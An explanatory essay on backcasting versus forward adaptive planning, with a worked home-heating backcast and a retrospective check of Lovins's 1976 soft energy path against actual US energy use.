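# Backcasting from a desired end state versus forward adaptive planning

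## Planning back from a goal and planning forward from the present

In backcasting, planners describe a future they want and then reason back from it to what they would have to do now. In forward adaptive planning, they start from present conditions, choose a next step, observe its effects, and revise the plan by rules they agreed on beforehand. Both methods took shape in the 1970s, in arguments over energy and the environment, and the people who developed them complained that planners relied too much on prediction.

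### Energy policy and the backward method

The best-known early statement of the backward method is *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976), published in *Foreign Affairs* by Amory Lovins, a consultant physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain. It compared two courses the United States could follow over the next fifty years. The "hard" path would extend existing policy, with more coal, oil, gas and nuclear power, much of it turned into electricity in large central stations. The "soft" path would use energy far more efficiently and move to modest-sized renewable sources, burning fossil fuels sparingly in the meantime. Lovins sketched American energy demand in 2000 at about 95 quadrillion BTU, while most official projections ranged from 130 to 170.

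Lovins also drew the two paths in different ways, and later planners took this part of his work from him. He drew the hard path by looking ahead "one power station at a time", which treated a trend as inevitable. For the soft path, he worked "backward from a strategic goal" and asked what the country must do, and when, to reach it. Lovins thought this procedure revealed a course that nobody would find by what he called "incremental ad-hocracy".

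His reason was that the two paths compete. Money, skilled labour and political attention that go into large plants are unavailable for insulation and solar heating, and the grid and industries that grow up around the plants make the other course harder every year. Each new station can look sensible given the last one, and no one ever chooses the destination. One of his examples shows how a distant goal can change a decision today. Suppose a town is installing district heating, which pipes hot water to many buildings. If it stores the water in tanks that each serve a neighbourhood, solar collectors, heat pumps or waste heat from a factory can later replace whatever heats the tanks at first. A planner has much more reason to insist on tanks of that size when planning for 2025 than when planning only for next winter.

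Lovins's work, the founding example of backcasting, left some room for revision. He wrote that the general direction had to be settled soon but that the details of the energy system of 2025 would stay open into the twenty-first century, and he expected "much trial and error."

He was also not the first to start from a desired future. In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre for such work in 1957, and its approach, known as *La Prospective*, became part of the national plan in the early 1960s. Pierre Massé, who introduced it there, described the task as "not so much about divining the future as constructing it" (translated in Hughes, 2011, *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*). *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) names another forerunner, the "normative forecasting" that Erich Jantsch described in 1967.

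Lovins called his own procedure "backwards-looking analysis". The lasting name, "backcasting", came from John Robinson, whose *Energy backcasting* (1982) proposed a general method for such studies. Robinson objected to analysts presenting forecasts and models as objective, because this hid how much present political choices shape the outcome. Hughes recounts that he wanted the field to move from prediction and likelihood to "feasibility and choice". His *Futures under glass* (1990), subtitled "A recipe for people who hate to predict", recommended the method for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, and for environment and development problems as well as energy. Robinson also allowed for working back from a future that people want to avoid. Quist notes that in either case he meant the exercise to compare how feasible different futures are and what consequences each would have.

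### Ecology and the forward method

The forward method grew out of dissatisfaction with environmental impact assessment, which many governments had begun to ask for to study the likely effects of projects such as dams and pipelines. C. S. Holling, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, led a group that worked with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna. *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, Bazykin and colleagues, 1978) argued that governments should replace the whole process. Assessors typically received a project after its designers had made all the important decisions. They then measured whatever they could and produced a long description of the site's current state, which gave little indication of how the site would respond to disturbance.

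Holling and colleagues thought more data would not solve this problem, because most of what there is to know about any particular ecosystem or society is unknown. People have always coped with ignorance by trial and error, but it works only under three conditions that they identified: someone must survive the experiment to learn from it, the experiment must not change the environment irreversibly, and the experimenter must be willing to start again. Large modern projects often fail to meet these conditions. Engineers can test the parts of a nuclear plant until they fail, but not the whole plant. Even when a mistake is reversible in principle, the money and prestige already invested in a plan push people to patch it when they should drop it.

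The group proposed designing policies so that trial and error could work again. This is adaptive management, the form of forward adaptive planning that treats management actions as experiments. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary for officials and executives, describes what went wrong in one case without it. Spraying in Canada suppressed the spruce budworm, an insect that kills conifers, and saved the timber industry and many jobs. But years of spraying also left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks, and by then the few remaining alternatives were expensive.

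Besides uncertainty about nature, Holling and colleagues pointed out that goals change. The managers of a forest or a fishery may first want steady employment, then a few years later environmental standards, and later still economic return. If they have designed everything around the original aim, they may have ruled out what they now want. This is a direct challenge to anyone who proposes to fix an end state and work back from it.

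Lovins and Holling both worried about losing options. Lovins blamed a series of small steps that nobody had compared with a goal, while Holling blamed large commitments to plans that were too hard to abandon. Both used nuclear power as an example, and it can fit both arguments because a country can drift into an inflexible commitment through small steps.

### A forecast, two kinds of scenario and a backcast

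Much confusion about these methods comes from treating all statements about the future as the same kind. Suppose a city council has to decide whether to build a second road bridge to relieve traffic in its centre.

Suppose engineers count vehicles, look at population growth and conclude that car trips across a river will probably rise by a fifth by 2045. They have made a forecast, a statement of what is likely to happen, usually based on present conditions and trends. In *The Field of Scenarios*, a working paper that clarifies the vocabulary, Goeminne and Mutombo link forecasts to the question "What will happen?" and consider them best suited to the short term, while outside factors are still fairly steady.

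The council might instead ask what *can* happen. Its planners write three or four stories: cheap electric cars fill the streets, or half the office workers stay at home, or the port closes and the lorries vanish. These are exploratory scenarios. Nobody has to believe that any one of them is likely. Their use is to let the council see whether the bridge would still be a good purchase in each. (The word "scenario" came into policy work from the film industry. Hughes reports that Herman Kahn, an analyst of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, gets the credit for borrowing it.)

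A group of residents describes the centre they would like in 2045, where most people arrive by tram, by bicycle or on foot and a ten-year-old can cross the main street alone. This is a normative scenario, a picture of the future that people choose because they want it. It includes neither an estimate of how likely that future is nor a plan for reaching it.

A backcast identifies the steps needed to reach the goal. If trams are to carry most visitors by 2045, the line should be running by about 2040, which means starting construction by 2035 and keeping a strip of land free until then. The council owns that land and is selling it in plots, so it would have to stop selling this year. The approach road to the new bridge may also need the same strip, a conflict that an engineer working only from the traffic forecast would have no reason to look for.

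A council that plans forward adaptively could put off planning for 2045. It could close one street to cars for six months and record journeys and shop takings. Before the closure, it would agree how large a fall in takings would make it reopen the street. With this approach, planners decide what to do next and what would justify changing course.

Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real studies to combine the two approaches. In 1972 a team at the oil company Shell presented scenarios to its managers, but Hughes describes the team as almost certain that oil supplies would tighten unless the importing countries cut their consumption together, which amounts to a forecast. Backcasters need forecasts too. Quist describes a Swedish version of the method, developed by Höjer and Mattsson, in which analysts first compare the forecast with the future they want and backcast only if present trends look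 likely to miss it. The council would be wise to do the same, since trams are expensive and traffic might decrease on its own.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

If engineers forecast that a city's car trips will rise by a fifth by 2045 and they rise by only two per cent, traffic counts will show that the forecast was wrong. A backcast that describes the same city with trams in 2045 is not refuted if the trams are never built. It consists of two claims, that the city could reach this future and that reaching it would be worthwhile, and both can be true even if a later council sells the land for the tram line. To refute the claim of feasibility, a critic has to show that some step was impossible, for instance that the line would have cost more than the city could ever borrow. Whether the future was worth reaching is partly a matter of values, so a critic of that claim has to argue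 about what people want.

An apparent success is just as hard to interpret. The centre might empty of cars because fuel became too expensive, even if the plan had no effect. Lovins distinguished his two paths by the technical and political structure of the energy system, not by the amount of energy used. So even if American demand in 2000 had matched his figure exactly, that would not have shown that the country had taken the soft path.

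Backcasts can still be checked, because they contain smaller claims that engineers and economists can test. Lovins thought, for example, that Americans could double their energy efficiency by about the turn of the century with little or no change in how they lived. That claim is conditional on determined effort, but evidence on costs and equipment bears on it even if the effort was never made.

Readers have disagreed about whether *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study of population, resources and pollution, made a prediction or a conditional claim. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, list it among the embarrassments in the history of prediction, next to the declarations that humans would never fly. Goeminne and Mutombo think such distrust rests largely on a misreading, since the study showed where the world was heading if nothing profound changed.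 They have a point, but a conditional claim can also be wrong, and here the fault lay in the model that connected the condition to the result. One critic, cited by Hughes, found that adding technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it postponed the predicted catastrophes indefinitely.

Forecasts have their own problem because people act on them. If the council builds the bridge because its engineers expect more traffic, the bridge may attract that traffic and make the forecast look more accurate than it would have been otherwise. Lovins called the projections of his day a "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this reason.

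Forward adaptive plans need another standard because they may not specify an end state. IIASA proposed that an environmental programme has not failed if its managers use the surprises to improve their policies. That is too generous, because managers can learn a great deal while the forest dies. A stricter test would be whether they changed course when the evidence warranted it, and whether the result was better than a fixed plan would have given. The second part is harder to judge, since the fixed plan was usually never carried out. Because the two methods have no common measure of success, counting how often each "came true" would mean very little.

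### Deep uncertainty and advanced AI

Deep uncertainty exists when decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how their actions lead to results, how probable different futures are, or how to value those futures. It differs from ordinary risk, such as an insurer faces, where the odds can be estimated from past cases.

People who plan for the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to match and exceed people at most important work, have no earlier transition of this kind to learn from. They also disagree about how fast it will happen, how the systems will behave and what a good outcome would be. They can't rely much on forecasts, so they have turned to both of the methods that depend on forecasts less. The case for working backward, which Lovins made about power stations, is that early decisions may close off later ones, and without some picture of a good outcome it is hard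 to tell which of those losses matter. The case for working forward is that knowledge of AI changes so quickly that parts of a detailed plan may be out of date before anyone carries them out.

The objections also apply here. A goal that people set now may reflect little more than what they can currently imagine. Holling's first condition for trial and error is that somebody must be left to learn from the mistake, and some of these planners fear that a mistake with advanced AI would leave nobody to do so.

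## How to carry out a backcast

The term "backcasting" covers many procedures. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) counted 753 papers published between 1973 and 2022 and concluded that readers can learn little about what a study did from the label alone. Many versions adapt six steps that Robinson published in 1990. As Quist summarises them, the analyst determines the objectives of the study, specifies goals, constraints and targets, describes the present system, specifies the outside conditions that the plan takes as given, constructs a scenario, and analyses its impacts. If the scenario is physically inconsistent or harmful, the analyst revises it.

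Suppose a government wants to cut emissions from home heating by 90% in 25 years. In this simplified example, the country has 15 million homes, each with its own gas or oil boiler. Boilers last 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, so owners replace a million of them every year.

### The question and the date

The government has to decide what counts as emissions from home heating. If it counts only what leaves the chimney, it could reach its goal by giving every home electric heaters that run on coal power. So it should count emissions from power stations too.

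It also needs a date that leaves time for equipment to wear out. Kishita and colleagues mention 40 to 50 years for plans that involve replacing the energy supply infrastructure. If the heating deadline were only ten years away, the country would have needed to stop selling fossil-fuel boilers five years ago, and could now meet the deadline only by scrapping boilers that still work.

The end date can also be too distant to be useful. The US Forest Service had access to scenarios for North American forests in 2090, far beyond its planning horizon. In *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting*, Hines, Schutte and Romero describe how their team worked back from these to 2035 to produce scenarios the agency could use.

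Before going further, planners should check, as in Höjer's Swedish version, that the goal requires structural change. If it doesn't, ordinary planning will do. Replacing old boilers with better ones as they wear out might cut heating emissions by ten per cent, but it won't cut them by 90 per cent.

### A picture, a number or a list of conditions

The end state can be a full picture of life in the chosen year, a numerical target, or a list of conditions that any acceptable future has to meet.

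A full picture of the heating goal might show houses with heat pumps in their back yards, flats on a district network, and an electricity grid that can meet demand in the coldest week of January. Robinson's early energy work described the end state in this way, by modelling the whole economy in the final year and then working out its energy demand. The analyst then has to check that the parts fit together, including whether there is room for the heat pumps and whether the grid can supply millions of them when they switch on at once. People can also say whether they like or dislike a picture more easily than they can a percentage.

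The Alliance for Strategic Sustainable Development's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development (FSSD)* lists four drawbacks of backcasting from a detailed picture of the distant future. Large groups struggle to agree on the details, and new technology may make them obsolete. It is also hard to know whether a given picture is sustainable, or to compare plans that start from different pictures.

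A numerical target avoids most arguments over details. One Japanese project that Kishita and colleagues describe started from an 80 per cent cut in national carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and used simulations to look for technically feasible routes. Planners can calculate with a number, and anyone else can check the result. But a number can look more objective than it is, because it depends on assumptions. The Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme, which ran from 1993 to 2001, aimed to make meeting people's needs twenty times more environmentally efficient. Quist traces the figure to the formula I = P × A × T, in which environmental impact (I) equals population (P) times wealth per head (A) times the impact of producing and using one unit of wealth (T). If population doubles, wealth per head grows fivefold and total impact has to halve, then T must fall by a factor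 of 2 × 5 × 2, or 20. If wealth per head only tripled, the factor would be 12. A numerical target also leaves out whatever nobody thought to count. If it covers only heating emissions, for example, households could achieve a 90 per cent cut by barely heating their homes.

The Natural Step, a Swedish non-profit whose method Ikea and other companies have used, prefers to define the end state by conditions it must meet. Its founding researchers identified the basic mechanisms by which people damage nature and society, then negated each one. In a sustainable society, substances from the Earth's crust, such as fossil carbon, do not steadily build up in nature, and neither do substances that society produces, such as CFCs. Physical damage to nature, such as overfishing, does not steadily increase, and people do not live under conditions that systematically undermine their capacity to meet their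 needs.

*Backcasting* (Holmberg, 1998) explains how a company applies these principles. The company defines the conditions for a sustainable society, compares its current activities and skills with them, imagines what it could do in the future, and looks for flexible strategies to get there. *Backcasting* (Holmberg and Robert, 2000) says the principles should not overlap and should be general enough to help different sectors coordinate. The Alliance adds that they should be necessary, so that planners do not rule out acceptable futures, and sufficient, so that any future that meets them all is sustainable.

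The Alliance defends this approach by comparing it with chess. A good player knows what checkmate is and chooses moves that bring it closer, without deciding early on which squares the pieces will occupy at the end, since many final positions will do. This is a good argument against detailed pictures, but chess players agree on what checkmate is, while two sides in a dispute over heating bills could both appeal to the principle about people's needs. The conditions also lack the dates that manufacturers need. A rule against steadily accumulating fossil carbon implies that gas boilers must go eventually, but it doesn't set a deadline.

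It makes sense to use all three for the heating plan. Conditions can define what is acceptable, such as that no household goes cold or spends more than a set share of its income on heat. Planners can derive deadlines from the number and the date. One or two pictures show whether the conditions can all hold at once, and planners should be more willing to discard the pictures than the conditions, the number or the date.

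### The present and what the plan takes as given

Robinson and Holmberg both have planners set the goal before describing the present. Holmberg hoped that this order would free people from some of their beliefs about today's situation.

The description should cover whatever could slow the change down. For the heating plan, total emissions matter less than the age of the boilers, the number sold each year and the number of people who can install alternatives. Suppose the country has 4,000 heat-pump installers and each new installer needs two years of training.

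The analyst also lists the outside conditions, or exogenous variables, such as the number of homes, the price of gas and the sources of electricity. Each is an assumption that could be wrong. If power stations still burn some gas in year 25, the heat pumps will use up part of the tenth that the plan allows.

### Working back to milestones

Descriptions of backcasting tend to be vague about how to build the pathway. Hines and colleagues found few specifics on this in the literature. Quist compared four versions of the method and concluded that the step of looking back was underdeveloped, even in the two that treated it as a separate step.

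In the heating example, someone reasoning from the present would probably turn the target into an annual rate. If emissions fall by the same proportion r every year, then (1 − r)²⁵ = 0.1, and r is about 0.088, or 8.8 per cent a year. This rate is a useful measure of how ambitious the goal is. But a country might meet it for a few years, and so appear to be on course, through loft insulation and lower thermostats while shops went on selling gas boilers.

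By year 25, hardly any home can still be burning fossil fuel. A boiler lasts 15 years, so sales of fossil-fuel boilers have to end around year 10, because any sold later would still be running in year 25. This date can be found only by working backward, subtracting the life of the equipment from the final year, and not from the 8.8 per cent figure or a forecast of boiler sales.

The exact date depends on how the country uses the tenth of emissions that may remain. If shops sell fossil-fuel boilers as usual until year T and then stop, the share of homes that still have one in year 25 is (T − 10)/15. That share is one tenth when T is 11.5. If sales continue until year 15, a third of homes will still have one, and the country will miss its goal badly. Insulation that halved the heat every home needs would let a fifth of homes keep their boilers, but it would move the last sale only to year 13.

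The planner can then treat year 10 as a new end state and ask what has to be in place before it. Suppose an installer can fit 50 heat pumps a year. A million replacements a year require 20,000 installers, 16,000 more than the country has. If colleges can graduate 2,000 a year, they need eight classes to train them all, and the first has to start its two-year course within about a year. Suppose also that manufacturers need five years to convert their factories and that parliament takes two years to pass a law.

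| Year | What must be true | Why by then | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Heating emissions are a tenth of today's | This is the goal | The government |
| 10 | Shops no longer sell fossil-fuel boilers | Boilers last 15 years | Retailers and installers |
| 10 | 20,000 people can install heat pumps | Owners replace a million boilers a year | Colleges and heating firms |
| 5 | A law sets the end date for sales | Manufacturers need five years' notice | Parliament |
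| 3 | A bill is ready | Parliament needs two years | The energy ministry |
| 1 | The first training courses begin | Eight classes must graduate by year 10 | The education ministry and colleges |

The most urgent step is a course for heating engineers, which few people would have ranked first among climate policies.

The boiler date is firm because boilers wear out at a roughly known rate. Other goals do not yield such firm dates. In *Backcasting*, the novelist and workshop facilitator Karl Schroeder tried to work back from a world in which democracy had recovered from semi-authoritarian rule. He gave this world nine features, including a free press and reformed taxes, and removed them a few at a time to see what might have come before. He found no single order in which they had to arrive. When no similar constraint connects the steps, a backcast offers one route among several, and planners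 should not present its milestones as necessary.

### Testing the pathway

Robinson wanted analysts to examine whether a scenario was physically, technically, socially and economically feasible, and what policies it would require. A good way to begin is to run the pathway forward, as Hines and colleagues did for the forests. They took 12 factors, such as the economy and technology, and imagined each first in 2060 and then in 2035. Then they followed each forward again to 2090 to see whether its course was plausible.

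Running the heating plan forward lets planners account for people's reactions. Once shops stop selling gas boilers, owners who distrust heat pumps may repair their old boilers instead. If this stretches a boiler's life from 15 years to 20, a third of homes will still be burning fuel in year 25, even though the government met every earlier milestone. The planners could set an earlier date for the last sale or pay people to give up old boilers, but they would not have seen the need from the backward calculation alone.

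The analyst also has to specify whether households or taxpayers will pay. If a heat pump costs 5,000 euros more than a boiler, installing a million a year costs an extra 5 billion euros a year. The plan should also include ways to deal with opposition. Landlords would be paying for heat pumps that lower their tenants' bills, gas network companies would be losing customers, and a new government could repeal the law in year 8. Grants might win over the landlords. If no such measure works, the analyst has to change the pathway or, failing that, the goal.

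### Bringing in the people who have to act

Robinson's steps end with an analysis and recommendations for policymakers. The criteria for a desirable future come from outside the study, and Quist points out that Robinson did not specify who should set them. Quist's framework, which draws on his work with Philip Vergragt, brings in companies, research bodies, government, public interest groups and the public. In its five steps, participants agree on the problem and the assumptions, develop a vision, work back from it, turn it into an agenda for follow-up, and get organisations to take up the results.

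The last two steps have no counterpart in Robinson's list. Participation also changes the step of working backwards. In Quist's version, this step includes what Kishita and colleagues call a "what-how-who analysis" of what has to change, how it could change and who would have to change it. An energy ministry analyst can write "colleges" in the last column of the heating table, but only someone who runs a college knows whether it can find teachers for the course.

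Participants and researchers can divide the work, as they did in SusHouse, a European project on sustainable households that ran from 1998 to 2000. Participants held workshops to think up new ways of meeting household needs such as food and clean clothes. Researchers turned the ideas into scenarios and assessed them for environmental gain, consumer acceptance and economic credibility. Participants then discussed the results at another workshop and proposed research, policies and other follow-up.

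Quist counts learning and cooperation, as well as the scenarios themselves, among the possible goals of a participatory backcast. This is reasonable, but it makes the project harder to fault, because participants can learn a lot even if nothing else changes. Vergragt warned that sharing a vision is not enough to get it implemented, and that organisers also need to understand participants' interests and reasons for taking part.

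### How backcasts go wrong

Some of the usual faults appeared at a three-day workshop on Europe's fresh water, held in Paris in January 2010. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) reports that 35 people attended, about half of them from outside the project. Four groups worked back from 2050, each using a different scenario for Europe's development. Together they listed 243 actions, milestones, obstacles and opportunities.

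All four started from nearly the same goal of sustainable management, supply and use of water, but each made it secondary to something else, such as economic interest or security. Kok and colleagues took this as a sign that the participants had engaged with the stories. It also meant that the participants were aiming for sustainable water "as far as possible", a goal that almost any future could satisfy.

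A group can also lose the goal by describing an end state that is just today's world with a few improvements. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises groups to explore a range of possible futures first, so that the desired one does not become a simple projection of the present. A group can spot this mistake when it works back from the end state and finds nothing that anyone would have to stop doing. For example, a plan to put an efficient new gas boiler in every home would be popular and easy to carry out, but it would not come close to cutting emissions to a tenth of today's level.

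The organisers in Paris asked participants to specify what each action was, who would take it, and why, how, when and for how long. Participants gave plenty of dates but said much less about who would act and how. Some could not tell actions from milestones, so Kok and colleagues analysed the two together. All four groups included raising public awareness, but with different dates and organisers. Vague entries like these are easy to spot because a reader cannot tell who is responsible for them.

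None of the four pathways seemed to have enough money to reach its goal, even though every group had listed lack of money as an obstacle. The DPMC cautions that people can remain too optimistic even when they work backward. When a group has not tested its pathway, usually nobody in the group loses money or votes against the pathway.

The facilitators in Paris said backcasting was difficult, and Kok and colleagues agreed that reasoning backwards "is not easy to master". Schroeder has seen groups at conferences describe the end state as if it had always existed, or jump from conspiring in a beer hall one year to seizing power the next. A written backcast with this problem tends to list many projects for the next few years and nothing between those and the goal. Of the 13 Paris participants who filled in a questionnaire, 11 were satisfied with the exploratory scenarios from the earlier workshops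 but only 7 with the strategies from the backcast.

It can help to use shorter steps, as Hines and colleagues did with a midway date, and to allow more time. Kok and colleagues suggested that a backcast should perhaps not be concentrated in one workshop. In the earlier SusHouse project, the researchers expected to do all their backcasting in a single workshop, but it continued through much of the project, partly in workshops and partly while they wrote and analysed the scenarios.

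## How the goal-based energy scenarios compare with what happened

Both dates in Lovins's soft energy path, 2000 and 2025, have now passed. His figure for total American energy use in 2000 was nearly right, but his mix of sources for that year was badly wrong. The country is still far from his end state for 2025, in which "soft" technologies would meet virtually all of its energy needs.

Lovins warned in a footnote that the proportions in his charts were "only indicative and illustrative", so it would be unfair to fault him for errors of a few per cent. But on the supply side, the gaps between his charts and what happened are many times larger than that.

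### Total energy use

When Lovins wrote, the United States was using about 75 quads a year (a quad is a quadrillion BTU, or about 1.06 exajoules). His sketch put use in 2000 at 95 quads, far below most official projections. Actual use that year was about 99 quads.

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared the long-range forecasts of the 1970s with actual US energy use, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. Many forecasters had assumed that energy use would keep rising in step with the economy, as it had for decades. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, by Dupree and West, put US energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, but actual use was 103. After the embargo, Dupree cut the forecast to 172, which was still more than 65 per cent too high.

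Hudson and Jorgenson, two prominent energy forecasters, did little better in 1979 with an econometric model, a set of equations fitted to past data. They expected 168 exajoules in 2000, more than 60 per cent too much. Oil and electricity cost about as much in 2000 as they had assumed, so prices don't explain the error. Craig and colleagues cite a later study in which models of this kind gave the right total only when the modellers put in prices several times higher than the real ones. The study's explanation was the models' treatment of technological change, in which high energy prices cannot lead to new inventions such as a better refrigerator.

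More elaborate models were not necessarily better. IIASA spent several years and millions of dollars on a study of future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, then used some of the study's main assumptions to reproduce its results almost exactly with a hand calculator.

Lovins's estimate was less unusual than the range of official projections suggests, and within two years of his article other estimates had come down a long way towards his. Lovins mentioned in the article that an institute at Oak Ridge had lowered its estimate for 2000 to between 101 and 126 quads, and that a National Research Council panel was considering figures as low as 70. In *A Critique of Amory Lovins' Soft Energy Paths*, Simard (1978) summarised three reviews requested by a government nuclear research office. One of the review groups had collected estimates for 2000 that averaged 118.8 quads, and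 none was as high as the 160 quads that the reviewers used for Lovins's hard path.

The match also depends on the year chosen for the comparison. Craig and colleagues point out that Lovins's curve was falling at the end of the century, while actual use rose by 1.7 per cent a year in the 1990s, from 87 exajoules to 103. If his curve was falling to about 100 exajoules in 2000, it was probably some 15 per cent too high in 1990. The two lines crossed close to 2000, the year most forecasters had chosen as their end point.

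### Where the energy came from

Lovins cared less about the total than about the kind of energy system that produced it, and on this the outcome was much further from his scenario. According to Craig and colleagues, renewable sources provided 26 per cent of supply in his scenario for 2000, but the actual share was 7 per cent.

The energy shares that Craig and colleagues print need correcting before they can be compared. The scenario's shares are 26 per cent for oil and gas, 23 for coal, none for nuclear power and 26 for renewables, which add up to only 75. The shares for the actual supply are 63 per cent for oil and gas, 22 for coal, 22 for nuclear power and 7 for renewables, which add up to 114. In the scenario, the missing 25 points probably belong to oil and gas. In the actual supply, the error is almost certainly in the nuclear figure. Craig and colleagues say elsewhere that a third of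 all American energy went into making electricity in 2000, so a nuclear share of 22 per cent would mean that reactors supplied two thirds of that energy. The other three shares leave 8 per cent for nuclear power, which is close to its 8.5 per cent share in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Neither correction changes the comparison for renewables much.

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who writes on the history of energy, reads a larger renewable share from the scenario and finds a larger error. *Energy at the Crossroads* (Smil 2006) puts the share at 30 per cent, or about 32 exajoules, compared with the 3.2 exajoules that new renewable sources supplied in 2000. Smil leaves large hydroelectric dams out of the actual figure, which seems fair because Lovins's definition of a soft technology requires a scale matched to local needs. The scenario had about four to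 ten times as much renewable energy as was actually supplied, depending on how one reads the chart and which sources one counts.

In Lovins's scenario, soft technologies overtake even the most hopeful official estimates of nuclear output from the 1990s on and supply nearly all energy by 2025. The U.S. Energy Information Administration puts total U.S. energy consumption in 2025 at 96.26 quads, of which renewables supplied 8.83, or about 9 per cent, and fossil fuels 82 per cent. The agency now counts wind, solar and hydroelectric power by the electricity they produce. It used to count the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity, which is a larger amount. The older method would therefore give renewables a higher share, but still nowhere near "virtually all".

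Much of that 9 per cent isn't soft by Lovins's definition either. He excluded huge solar collectors in the desert that feed the national grid, because they deliver energy in a form and on a scale that most uses do not need. He also thought a solar economy could do without cheap photovoltaic panels, which he grouped with the "exotic" methods, but they have been the fastest-growing form of solar power. Their cost has fallen by 99.9 per cent since he wrote, according to *The Road Not Yet Taken*, a 2026 article from RMI, the institute Lovins founded.

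Lovins expected total energy use to decline gradually after 2000. It peaked at 99 quads in 2007 and was less than 3 per cent lower in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What's New* (2026). Charles Komanoff, writing about three decades after Lovins's article, noted that the United States was using 25 per cent more oil and 75 per cent more coal than in the mid-1970s, and emitting 35 per cent more greenhouse gases. Lovins had wanted to use fossil fuels sparingly, as a bridge to renewable energy. Although his total was correct, most of the energy came from fossil fuels, which is a poor result by his own standard.

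### What the matching total proves

Lovins drew his renewable curve on the assumption that soft technologies would get "aggressive support". Forty years later he assessed the result in Trellis' *A trip down the soft energy path*. He points out that he never offered the path as a forecast, and he concedes that his foresight about demand "wasn't matched on the supply side". He says federal policy was largely hostile to renewables for 32 of the 40 years. Renewables took off around 2010, "roughly 35 years late".

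Lovins gives two other reasons why the mix of fuels differed from his scenario. The first is that experts in the 1970s thought natural gas was scarce, so Congress barred power stations from using it between 1978 and 1987 and promoted coal. Lovins shared the mistake about gas and calls it the article's main error. He had also expected coal mining to less than double at its peak, but it grew 2.16-fold. The second reason is that Congress let car efficiency standards stagnate for about two decades after oil prices collapsed in 1985–86. The standards, set in 1975, had helped cut oil use per dollar of output by 5.2 per cent a year.

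This is a reasonable defence of the supply side, because a conditional plan does not fail as a plan when nobody carries it out. But the same defence makes it harder to credit the plan with the correct total. If most of the support didn't come, either something else must have held demand down or efficiency needed less support than he thought.

One rival explanation is the price of oil. Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* shows that energy use and economic output rose together until 1973. The oil shocks then ended this pattern, and energy use stayed more or less flat while the economy grew. The economy also grew more slowly than many forecasters had expected. When Lovins adjusts his figure for actual growth, the gap shrinks from 4.0 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The adjustment is sensible, but it shows that the total depends on economic growth as well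 as energy policy. One of the review groups that Simard summarised also warned that comparing energy use per dollar between countries can mislead, because countries produce different mixes of goods and services. The same caution applies when comparing one country at two dates.

A projection can be accurate for one year even when it gets the trend wrong. The 1963 study *Resources in America's Future*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, projected American energy use from 1960 to 2000 and was about right for 1980. It projected steady growth, but actual use grew faster than projected in the 1960s, then slowed sharply after the embargo, which the study did not predict. The two errors cancelled out in 1980. By 2000 they no longer did, and the study's middle projection of 141 exajoules was more than a third too high.

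Lovins's total rested on better reasoning than that, but he did little working backward. He based the near-doubling of efficiency on a review of practical measures, such as insulation and more efficient engines. This was an engineer's estimate of what existing equipment could do, and a forecaster could have used it just as well. The California Energy Commission did something similar in the 1970s. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so the commission reasoned that demand from new air conditioners could not keep growing as it had. It correctly expected growth in electricity use to slow. Lovins and the commission both began with what people use energy for, which probably explains more of their accuracy than whether they reasoned forward or backward.

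By Lovins's count, the near-doubling of efficiency came in 2008. In 1973 the Chase Manhattan Bank had seen virtually no scope for saving energy except through minor curtailments, but the American economy then grew for decades with little growth in energy use. Lovins was right that this was feasible, although his plan did not bring it about.

### Hostile policy or a slow technology

In *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, a 2014 Scientific American article, Smil argues that every large change of fuel is slow because people have to replace so much equipment. He therefore rejects the idea that bad policy alone held up renewables. Coal supplied 5 per cent of the world's energy around 1840 and did not reach 50 per cent until 1900. Oil grew at almost the same pace at first, and natural gas grew more slowly. Smil expects any new source to take 50 to 75 years to gain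 a large share of the market.

On this view, Lovins's end state could not have been reached in 50 years, regardless of US policy. He wanted soft technologies to grow from almost nothing to almost all of the energy supply in less time than coal took to grow from 5% to 50%. If his schedule slipped by 35 years, it would end in 2060, 84 years after the article. That timing would be at least as consistent with Smil's account of energy transitions as with the explanation that lost subsidies caused the delay.

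Smil's evidence does not prove that the pace of energy transitions is fixed. He admits that it comes from three transitions, and nobody had planned any of them. He also saw no technical or financial reason for renewables to grow faster than earlier fuels had. Solar power has since grown so fast that this part of his argument looks weak for electricity, although it still holds for energy as a whole. More support after 1976 might have made solar panels cheap earlier, but nobody knows how much earlier, because no country provided that support at the scale Lovins proposed.

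Smil also objects to how advocates of soft energy argued. Bradley's (2016) *‘Lure of the Renewables’ (Vaclav Smil in 1987 for today)*, a post on a free-market blog, quotes him attacking their "arrogant insistence on the infallible orthodoxy of their normative visions". The charge does not fit Lovins's article very well, which left the details of 2025 open. Smil is just as hard on forecasters. He notes that in 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 2000, but the country had 81.5. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Energy Futures*, he would abandon detailed numerical forecasts.

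The nuclear figure also bears on Lovins's claim that the hard and soft paths exclude each other. The reviewers Oak Ridge enlisted doubted this. One group thought the two kinds of technology "can and must co-exist", and another thought a complete switch would require an unprecedented social consensus. Lovins says events have proved him right, because the two sides still fight over markets and political influence. They do compete, but the country has taken neither path. By 2000 it used roughly as much energy as in the soft path, but most of that energy came from the hard path's fuels, without the hundreds of new reactors. A planner who presented only those two scenarios would have left out the one closest to what happened.

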